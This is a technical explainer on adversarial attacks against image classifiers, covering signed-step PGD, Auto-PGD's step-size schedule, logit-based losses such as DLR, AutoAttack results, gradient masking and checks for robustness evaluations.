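The attack takes long steps while the target class is unlikely and its shortest steps once the target's probability reaches one half. The competition scored the average size of the change, with a penalty of 64 for each failure, so lower was better. With two models and no other tricks, this attack scored 39.82 and ordinary PGD scored 41.00. Part of this improvement of about 3% may come from another change, which gave more weight to the models that the image did not yet fool.

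### Why signed steps need not converge

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, treat the sign function as a special case of scaling each coordinate separately. Take the step

$$s_i = \alpha_t\, \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

If $v_i$ is the square of the current gradient entry $g_i$, the step is $\alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, as in PGD. If $v_i$ is the average of that entry's square over all steps so far, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the attack becomes AdaGrad, an older optimiser with a convergence proof for convex problems. AdaGrad's first step is also a signed step, because the average then contains only one gradient.

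Tao and colleagues cite simple convex problems on which signed steps never reach the optimum. The fault is not always the fixed step size. Consider the invented loss

$$L(\delta) = -|\delta_1 - \delta_2| - 0.5\,|\delta_1 + \delta_2|$$

The loss has its peak value of 0 at (0, 0) and a sharp ridge along the line $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. At (0.08, 0.04), the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so a signed step lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by the same amount. On the other side of the ridge, the gradient is (0.5, −1.5), and a signed step does the reverse. The sum of the coordinates therefore stays at 0.12. Unless a step lands exactly on the ridge, the attack keeps jumping across it. Even with shrinking steps, the loss gets no higher than −0.06, its value at (0.06, 0.06).

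Steps along the true gradient avoid this problem. Two steps, one on each side of the ridge, add up to a move in the direction (−1, −1), towards the peak. AdaGrad behaves similarly because both coordinates have nearly the same $v_i$ after a few steps.

Signed steps can converge under stronger assumptions, such as a smooth loss. But many networks use units that make the logits piecewise linear in the input, so their losses can have ridges of this kind. The example doesn't show how often such ridges stop a real attack from succeeding.

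The method that Tao and colleagues propose, AdaMI, uses the momentum of Dong and colleagues in both parts of the step:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\, m_i^2, \qquad s_i = \alpha_t\, \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i + c}}$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents huge steps when $v_i$ is close to zero. Adam, in contrast, averages the squares of the raw gradients. The paper proves that AdaMI converges at the optimal rate for convex problems, which for an attacker means a concave loss. As with earlier convergence proofs, that leaves out the losses of real networks.

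### Auto-PGD, line by line

Auto-PGD (APGD), from Croce and Hein, keeps the signed step and uses the attack's progress to determine when to shorten it. The user chooses only the number of iterations, $N$. For an L-infinity ball, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Set α = 2ε and take one ordinary step, $x^1 = \Pi(x^0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^0))$. Store whichever of $x^0$ and $x^1$ has the higher loss as the best point.
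2. Compute an ordinary PGD step from the current point: $z^{t+1} = \Pi(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t))$.
3. Combine it with the previous move and project again: $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$.
4. If $x^{t+1}$ has the highest loss so far, store it as the best point.
5. At a checkpoint, halve α if either of two conditions holds. Condition 1 is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Condition 2 is that the last checkpoint left α unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then.
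6. After halving α, continue from the best point.
7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 until the attack has used its $N$ iterations, then return the best point.

For an L2 ball, the normalised gradient replaces the signed one. The best point here is the one with the highest loss, so an evaluation should also record any misclassified point found during the attack.

The first step is 2ε, the full width of the ball. If we ignore the pixel range, this step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, wherever the attack starts. The momentum in line 3 uses the attack's positions after projection. If a pixel value has stayed at the edge for two iterations, its previous move is zero, so momentum doesn't push it outward when the gradient reverses.

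Condition 1 detects a cycle between two points, because at most half of the steps in such a cycle raise the loss. A cycle of four points can raise the loss on three steps and lower it on the fourth. Exactly 75% of the steps then raise the loss, so condition 1 does not apply, but condition 2 does, because revisiting the same points never improves the best loss.

Croce and Hein put the first checkpoint 22% of the way through the $N$ iterations, and they round every checkpoint up to a whole iteration. Each later gap is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, with a minimum of 6%, so the gaps after the first are 19%, 16%, 13%, 10%, 7% and then 6% each. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves α at every checkpoint, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93 and to ε/128 for the last iteration.

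With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220. A longer run therefore explores with large steps for longer, and Croce and Hein observed that its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. Because the checkpoints depend on the number of iterations $N$, the user has to fix $N$ beforehand, and continuing a finished run of 100 iterations for another 100 is not the same attack as a run of 200.

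### How halving ends the cycle

The two-coordinate example shows the effect of the step-size rule. The table leaves out the momentum term to keep the arithmetic short. The attack starts at (0, 0) with ε = 0.1, so the first step size is 0.2. The first coordinate immediately reaches its best allowed value, 0.10, and stays there. The second coordinate's best value is 0.03.

| Iterations | Step size | Second coordinate alternates between | Best value so far | Loss there |
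|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 0.2 | 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.0596 |
| 23–41 | 0.1 | 0.00 and 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.0436 |
| 42–57 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.0416 |
| 58–70 | 0.025 | 0.025 and 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.0401 |
| 71–80 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 and 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.0401 |
| 81–87 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 and 0.025 | 0.03125 | −0.0400 |

At each step size, the attack cycles between two points. This meets condition 1 at the next checkpoint, so the attack halves the step size and restarts from the better point. A single halving doesn't always help, as in iterations 71 to 80, but the error can't stay large as the steps keep shrinking. By iteration 99 it is about 0.0003.

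The table also shows that exploration slows the attack. PGD with a fixed step of 0.04 reaches a loss of −0.0404 after three steps, and the halving attack does not beat that until iteration 58. Momentum makes the early phase more efficient. With the momentum term from line 3, the second coordinate goes from 0.10 to −0.025 and then to 0.0375, and the first cycle spans about ±0.043 instead of ±0.10.

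### APGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein tested APGD on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. They compared it with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without APGD's momentum. All the attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss and had 100 iterations and five restarts.

APGD beat the best of the six versions on 30 of the 43 models and tied it on two. On those 30, robust accuracy under APGD was lower by a median of about 0.3 percentage points and at most 1.9. These margins are small, but the best of six is a demanding standard because finding it takes six times the computation. With two other loss functions, APGD was best on 37 and 35 models.

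Averaged over all 43 models, robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the fixed setting that was most often the best. Momentum with a step of 2ε had a lower average, 54.70%, because it was a much stronger attack on a handful of unusual models. APGD's lead over the best fixed setting is therefore 0.84 or 0.70 points, depending on whether "best" means most often the best or lowest in average robust accuracy.

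Most of the gain comes from adapting the step size. With the step size fixed at ε/4, adding momentum lowered average robust accuracy by only 0.18 points. The drop was 0.52 points on the nine MNIST models and 0.09 on the rest.

The stronger argument for APGD is that no single fixed step size works well on every model. On a CIFAR-10 model from Shafahi and colleagues, robust accuracy under PGD without momentum was 44.45% with steps of ε/10 and 48.83% with steps of 2ε. On another model, from Mustafa and colleagues, the larger step worked better, with 17.04% for ε/10 and 4.39% for 2ε. Under APGD, accuracy was 43.30% on the first model, lower than with the best fixed step, and 4.48% on the second, close to the best.

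In a second, longer test, Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and compared it with APGD runs of 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. The loss in the fixed-step runs levelled off early.

APGD lost on 11 of the 43 models. The difference was less than 0.1 points on five of them and 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six, where PGD without momentum and with a step of 2ε did best each time. Croce and Hein suspect that these six defences distort the loss and make its gradient misleading. A signed step of 2ε always moves each pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so the attack tries one corner of the ball after another, which they compare to an informed random search. APGD starts with the same step size but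 then searches locally, which is the wrong choice if the local gradient is misleading.

Neither attack measured the robustness of those models well. On the model with the largest gap, PGD left 62.52% robust accuracy and APGD left 69.36%, while the full AutoAttack left 36.45%. The exceptions therefore support using other losses and attacks more than they support a step of 2ε.

### A disputed comparison

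Doldo and colleagues, whose method stops a fixed-step run when it starts to repeat itself, report instead that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD. They tested seven RobustBench models with ε = 8/255. APGD had 500 iterations per image, split across five random starts, and PGD had up to 500 iterations from one start with a fixed step of ε/4. Both maximised the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Dataset | Robust accuracy, APGD | Robust accuracy, fixed step | Difference |
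|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | +11.46 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | −0.47 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | +0.22 |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | +10.71 |
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | +7.33 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | +11.04 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | −1.23 |

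A positive difference means that APGD was the weaker attack. The two attacks are within about a point of each other on three models, so the evidence for the claim comes from the other four, where APGD is weaker by 7 to 11 points.

Croce and Hein had tested one of those four, the model from Carmon and colleagues. They measured 61.74% with a single APGD run of 100 iterations and 61.47% with five restarts, the set-up that Doldo and colleagues describe. The two papers differ by almost 8 points on what should be the same measurement, though their fixed-step results, 61.86% and 62.02%, nearly agree.

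This agreement makes a different radius or a mistake in preparing the images unlikely, because either would normally have changed the fixed-step result too, unless it affected only the APGD run. Both papers give the model's accuracy on unchanged images as 89.69%, so they probably tested the same network. Doldo and colleagues used AutoAttack's own implementation of APGD, and they report that changing the loss made only a marginal difference.

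The pattern across models doesn't reveal a cause either. XCiT-L12 has a large gap on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100, and both datasets have models with and without the gap. A tendency to cycle doesn't distinguish the models with a gap from those without one. Fixed-step PGD repeats itself early on the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12 but rarely on the two "Improving" models, yet all three have gaps of about 11 points.

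A fault in how the APGD runs were set up seems more likely than a weakness in the algorithm, though the published details don't show one. The 69.35% figure is higher than the 66.63% that Croce and Hein obtained on the same model with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It would be odd for a gradient attack with 500 iterations to do worse than Square Attack on a model where fixed-step PGD works well.

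The four large gaps are not good evidence that fixed steps beat APGD until someone reproduces them. Anyone rerunning the attacks should first check that APGD gives about 61.5% on the Carmon model. The other three results are more plausible and suggest that the two attacks are about equally strong on some models.

Doldo and colleagues also fairly criticize the original comparison, because a fixed-step attack uses its iterations better when it jumps to a new random start as soon as it repeats itself than when it spends 100 iterations on every start. The largest gain from jumping was about the same as APGD's typical lead over the best fixed setting. On the Carmon model, though, PGD with jumps left robust accuracy at 61.92%, still slightly above the 61.47% that Croce and Hein report for APGD.

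### Gains on the attacked model and on other models

Many papers on momentum pursue a different goal from measuring robust accuracy. They want transfer, which means that an image made on one model also fools others that the attacker can't inspect. Dong and colleagues tested both effects on ImageNet, making images on four ordinary networks and trying them on those four and on three adversarially trained ones. These are the average success rates:

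| Attack | On the attacked model | On other ordinary models | On adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| The same with momentum | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

Momentum more than doubled the success rate on other models but made no difference on the attacked one. The attacked models were undefended, and the basic method already succeeded on them almost every time, which left little room for improvement. Croce and Hein's comparison is a better test of whether momentum helps against the attacked model, because their models were harder to fool. They found a small gain.

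Dong and colleagues explain the transfer result as overfitting. In their account, plain iterative steps climb to a local maximum specific to one model's loss, while averaging many gradients keeps more of the direction that several models share. The results fit this explanation, as does the fact that FGSM transfers better than the basic iterative method despite being much weaker on the attacked model. Dong and colleagues also attacked several models at once by averaging their logits, and won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017.

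Later variants also aim to improve transfer. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) describes *Nesterov* momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, and variance tuning, which corrects the gradient using the spread of gradients from the previous iteration. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) averages the gradients at several points along the previous direction, which requires extra gradient computations at every step. Tao and colleagues present better transfer as the main experimental benefit of AdaMI.

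A higher transfer rate is weak evidence that an optimiser finds more adversarial examples on the model under attack. When the evaluator has full access to the model, the relevant evidence is the comparison on defended models, where adapting the step size helped more than momentum did.

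## The loss being maximised and gradients that mislead

A better step rule can't help an attack if the loss is flat where the attack starts, or if its gradient points the wrong way. Cross-entropy has both problems on some models.

### Why cross-entropy goes flat

Before simplification, the cross-entropy gradient from Croce and Hein has a separate term for the correct class:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

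The wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, so every term in the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. If $p_y$ is 0.9999, the gradient is at most a ten-thousandth as long as the largest difference $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$.

A signed step ignores the gradient's size, so a tiny gradient does harm only because computers round. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds that of a single rival by $m$, so that $p_y = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. The 32-bit numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart, so adding less than half that gap to 1 leaves it unchanged. The term $e^{-m}$ is that small once $m$ exceeds $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$. The computed $p_y$ is then exactly 1, and the gradient term that would lower the correct class's logit disappears.

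The other classes' terms stay nonzero at larger leads, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent very small numbers as long as they aren't added to 1. These terms become zero at a lead of roughly 90 to 100, or earlier if backpropagation multiplies them by other small numbers. The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel doesn't change once its gradient entry is zero.

A large lead does not necessarily mean that a model is robust. Multiplying all the logits by 20 changes no prediction, but it turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 20. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found this effect in defensive distillation, which trains one network with a softened softmax and then a second network on the first one's output probabilities. The second network feeds much larger values into its softmax, and standard attacks fail on it. Carlini and Wagner shrank those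 values, made two other minor changes to an existing attack, and reached a chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Croce and Hein repeated the idea with PGD on a CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 iterations at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, although all four versions classify every image identically.

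Dividing by too large a number, however, makes the softmax give nearly equal probabilities to all the classes, so the gradient pushes equally towards every wrong class instead of mainly towards the closest one. The best divisor depends on the model, so the evaluator has another setting to tune.

### Losses built from differences between logits

The margin loss avoids the softmax altogether. It comes from the attack that Carlini and Wagner presented in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and Croce and Hein write it as

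$$L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

This loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$, where $j$ is the strongest wrong class, and it does not shrink when the model is confident. The original attack looked for the smallest perturbation, so it cut the loss off at zero. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains, this let the attack concentrate on reducing the distance once the image had reached the target class. PGD has a fixed budget and does not need to minimise the distance, so it can use the loss without the cut-off.

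Adding the same number to every logit leaves the margin loss unchanged, but multiplying the logits rescales it. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could therefore still mask its gradient. Their alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, divides the margin by another difference:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 shows the difference:

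| Loss | Original logits | 5 added to each | Each multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.000000002 (0 in 32-bit arithmetic) |
| Margin | −1.0 | −1.0 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. The denominator also affects the direction of the search, because the loss is highest where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. The attack therefore tends to raise the logit of one incorrect class to the top instead of raising several partway.

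Croce and Hein compared the losses on the 43 L-infinity models from their step-size tests. Under APGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

The choice of loss also mattered little on the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. Their MNIST model kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the margin loss. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8% after 20 cross-entropy steps and 46.8% after 30 margin-loss steps. So cross-entropy can be slightly stronger when its gradient works properly.

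### Why several target classes help

An untargeted margin attack moves towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. That class's decision boundary may lie just outside the ball, while the boundary of a class with a lower logit lies inside it. A targeted attack keeps moving towards its chosen class even if another wrong class has a higher logit at first. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an untargeted attack as a substitute for targeting every class and keeping the closest result, one that takes less computation but is often less accurate.

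For a target class $t$, Croce and Hein change the DLR loss to

$$L_{\text{targeted}} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The new denominator is necessary. If $t$ were the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image, the old denominator would equal $z_y - z_t$, and the loss would stay at −1 with zero gradient.

They compared nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with five untargeted runs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12.5 points. It had some advantage because nine runs take more computation than five. But extra restarts on CIFAR-10 usually lower robust accuracy by a fraction of a point, so four more runs are unlikely to account for the largest gaps. On MNIST, the untargeted version was better on six of nine models and tied on one.

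### What AutoAttack contains and what it found

The four attacks in AutoAttack are:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes.
- The targeted fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), also with nine targets, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between the correct class and the target.
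- Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and uses only the model's output scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model it was 0.03 points higher, and the original paper had evaluated that model using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

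These are some of the robust accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
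| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Of the four attacks, all except targeted DLR did very badly on at least one of the 49 models. Targeted DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, while the largest shortfalls were 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB. Square was still the strongest single attack on nearly every MNIST model.

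The Pang model is the clearest evidence against cross-entropy. APGD left its accuracy at 89.48% when maximising cross-entropy, but reduced it to zero when maximising the targeted DLR loss with nine target classes. The targeting can't be the main reason for the difference, because untargeted DLR with five restarts reduced accuracy to 0.49%.

### The conjecture about gradient attacks

The runs in the restart experiment ended at similar losses, so Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients finds much better maxima than PGD. They inferred that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist, but expected gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

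On their own CIFAR-10 model, the conjecture has held up fairly well. AutoAttack lowered the model's robust accuracy by three points, and almost all of that drop came from gradient attacks, since targeted DLR alone reached 44.28%. A three-point drop matters when researchers rank defences by tenths of a point, but it doesn't overturn the claim that the model is robust.

The inference doesn't hold for all networks. DLR attacks use only gradients, yet they broke models on which cross-entropy PGD had found few adversarial examples. The 13 large drops may overstate the failure, because some of the original papers might have run PGD with poor settings. Comparing APGD with two different losses on the Pang model avoids that problem.

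One can defend a narrower version of the conjecture, that different gradient methods reach similar results if the gradient of the chosen loss is informative throughout the ball. Restarts don't test that condition, because a hundred thousand runs on a flat loss would also end at similar values.

### Steps that block the gradient

Gradient masking includes saturation, as in the distilled network, and defences that contain a step with no useful derivative. Rounding every pixel to black or white is a simple example. The output changes only when the pixel crosses 0.5, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation passes no gradient to the input.

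An attacker can get past a rounding step with a substitute gradient. The forward pass applies the rounding, but the backward pass treats the rounding as if it had left the pixel unchanged. This is the *straight-through estimator*, a technique for training networks with rounded values. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes it as essentially the same as the "Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation" that Athalye and colleagues used to break several defences. The substitute gradient is inexact, but its direction is often good enough for the attack to make progress.

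Discontinuities inside the network are harder to replace. The Xiao model keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a small change in the image can switch units on and off abruptly. In the table above, FAB had no effect on it, and both APGD attacks did worse than Square. Croce and Hein then ran Square with ten restarts and 10,000 queries, and accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the original paper.

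### The MNIST model with threshold filters

A network can also learn to mask its gradients without anyone designing it to. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model against L-infinity attacks with ε = 0.3, then tested it with L2 attacks. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at an L2 radius of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to alter the digit a person sees. An attack that used only the model's decisions, without gradients, showed that the model was much more fragile.

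The first layer explains a good deal of this. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives approximate formulas for three of its filters in one version of the model:

$$\max(0,\, 0.6(x - 0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\, 1.34(x - 0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\, 0.86(x - 0.7))$$

For a black pixel, $x = 0$ and all three outputs are zero. They stay at zero until the pixel's brightness passes 0.3, the most the training attack could add. This is a real defence against L-infinity changes of that size. An L2 attacker is allowed to brighten a few pixels by much more than 0.3, but the gradient through these filters is zero at a black pixel, so PGD gets no signal that doing so would help.

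*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* shows two images for which a gradient-free attack found an adversarial example perpendicular to the direction that PGD explored. The model looked more robust to L2 PGD than a model trained against L2 attacks, which should make any evaluator suspicious.

Restarts did not solve the problem across a wider range of MNIST models. In the L2 tests of *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, PGD with 10,000 restarts gave robust accuracies on average 10.1 points above the lowest robust accuracy any attack found, and 50.4 points above it in the worst case. For the paper's own gradient-free attack, the figures were 0.5 and 5.0.

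Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the same kind of model with several methods that don't depend on its exact gradients. One of them, the Pointwise Attack, adds black and white specks until the model makes a mistake, then restores the original pixels one at a time for as long as the mistake persists. Another estimates the gradient by changing each pixel by a finite amount and measuring the effect. If that amount is large enough, the estimate can detect a change beyond a flat stretch, where the true derivative is zero.

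The two groups disagree on how much L2 robustness remains. Schott and colleagues report that the smallest L2 perturbations that fool Mądry and colleagues' model are about as small as those for undefended networks, whereas Mądry and colleagues say their model is still more robust than an ordinary one. Schott and colleagues kept the best result from many attacks, while Mądry and colleagues used a single gradient-free attack with 2,000 steps. Schott and colleagues' result is the better guide because each attack can only overestimate robustness, and they tried more attacks.

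### Random defences and averaged gradients

Some defences use randomness each time they classify an image, for example by masking random pixels. The gradient then changes from one call to the next even if the image doesn't. A step that works for one random choice may be useless for the next, and the attacker can't know which choice will apply when the model classifies the final image.

The attacker should therefore maximise the average loss over the random choices. The gradient of this average is the average of the individual gradients, so the attack computes several gradients at the same point and averages them before each step. Athalye and colleagues called this *Expectation over Transformation*.

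Averaging matters a great deal for signed steps, because a small error can flip the sign of a gradient entry near zero and cause a full step in the wrong direction. Suppose the noise in an entry is normally distributed with a standard deviation four times the size of the entry's true value. A single gradient then has the correct sign about 60% of the time. The average of 20 independent gradients has a standard deviation $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times smaller, so its sign is correct about 87% of the time.

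Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against two kinds of random defence. Accuracy on the random-masking defence ME-Net fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% for the version with adversarial training and from 40.8% to 18.2% for the version without. On a group of five noisy networks, accuracy fell from 51.48% to 45.56%. They did not report the same attacks with a single gradient per step, so part of each drop may come from APGD and the other attacks in the set rather than the averaging.

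Cross-entropy worked better than DLR in all nine tests on randomised defences. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary may be misclassified on one call and classified correctly on the next. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, so later calls are more likely to misclassify the image too.

### Checks that expose a failed attack

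Croce and Hein credit Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines as seminal, but found that even papers trying to follow them could still get the evaluation wrong. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence because it leaves no settings to tune. Several cheaper checks can reveal that an attack has failed:

- Increase ε until the attack has to succeed. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can get at most 10% right on ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues cite a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, measured only with FGSM.
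- Compare one step with many. If FGSM beats PGD, the steps are too short or the gradient is misleading. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network trained on an artificial two-dimensional dataset resisted PGD but not FGSM or the basic iterative method, because these two ignore the size of the gradient.
- Run an attack that doesn't use gradients. It has less information than PGD, so it should find fewer adversarial examples. On the Pang model, Square left 35.82% accuracy and cross-entropy APGD left 89.48%, which is enough to show that APGD had failed.
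- Make adversarial examples on an ordinary model and try them on the defended one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends using examples that the ordinary model misclassifies with high confidence. If they work better than a direct attack, the direct attack is at fault.
- Count the zeros in the gradient, then divide the logits by a constant or switch to a logit loss. Neither change affects the model's predictions, so a large drop in accuracy means that the first loss was hiding adversarial examples.
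- For a random defence, increase the number of averaged gradients until accuracy stops falling, and classify each finished image several times.

A defence can pass some of these checks and still be weak. On the Zhang and Xu model, the best fixed-step PGD found more adversarial examples than Square did, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem. An attack using the targeted DLR loss found far more than either.

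### A 2026 claim about reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, claim that a different way of training makes classifiers much harder to attack with PGD. In their method, the network picks a class for each training image, sometimes at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. They compared this with ordinary supervised training on the same six-layer network, and they did test it with other attacks. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies:

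| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| L2 PGD, ε = 7, 250 steps | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| L-infinity PGD, ε = 8/255, 100 steps | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| L2 PGD images made on the supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The reinforcement-learning network's 51-point advantage under L2 PGD almost disappears under every other attack. Adversarial images made on the supervised network reduce its accuracy to 8.29%, while attacking it directly leaves 55.77%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the training masks gradients, which makes adversarial examples harder to find by following gradients but doesn't remove them.

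The paper gives the AutoAttack radius as 7.0 without naming the norm, so the APGD and Square figures are best compared within each row. Accuracy never rises from one attack to the next in the paper's results, so the Square figures may be running totals for the whole of AutoAttack. Reinforcement learning has no meaningful advantage under either reading.

Zou and colleagues attribute the masking to smaller gradients with unstable directions. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the supervised network and fell as low as −0.2 for the other network. The instability is a plausible cause, but the gradients' size is a less plausible one, because their L2 attack normalises each gradient and takes a step of the same length regardless of its size.

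Their L2 attack also seems to fail on some ordinary models. A supervised ResNet-18 without adversarial training kept 46.08% accuracy at ε = 7, 14 times the radius Croce and Hein use for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, would change every colour value by about 32 brightness steps. Zou and colleagues suggest the model resists the attack because deeper networks learn smoother representations. Saturated cross-entropy is at least as likely an explanation, since this network classified 99.91% of its training images correctly and was probably very confident. Dividing its logits by a constant would test whether saturation is the cause.

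Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave more promising results. This version kept 36.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under cross-entropy APGD, compared with 24.87% for supervised adversarial training, and it also did better under L-infinity PGD, Square and transferred images. Its lead was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the supervised version was 1.07 points more accurate under cross-entropy APGD.

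The comparison is confounded because reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the training data and supervised learning ran for 100. Training the supervised version for 2,000 passes too would show how much of the gain comes from the method.

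## How attack success grows with epsilon, and what adversarial training changes

A model's robust accuracy is a curve over ε, and the figure in a paper is usually one point on it.

### Why the best achievable loss cannot fall

Any perturbation that fits into a ball of radius 4/255 also fits into one of radius 8/255. Let $M(\epsilon)$ be the highest loss within radius ε:

$$M(\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d} L(f(x+\delta), y), \qquad \epsilon_1 \le \epsilon_2 \;\Rightarrow\; M(\epsilon_1) \le M(\epsilon_2)$$

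Any perturbation allowed at one ε is also allowed at every larger ε, so an image that has an adversarial example at one ε has one at every larger ε. True robust accuracy can therefore only stay level or fall as ε grows.

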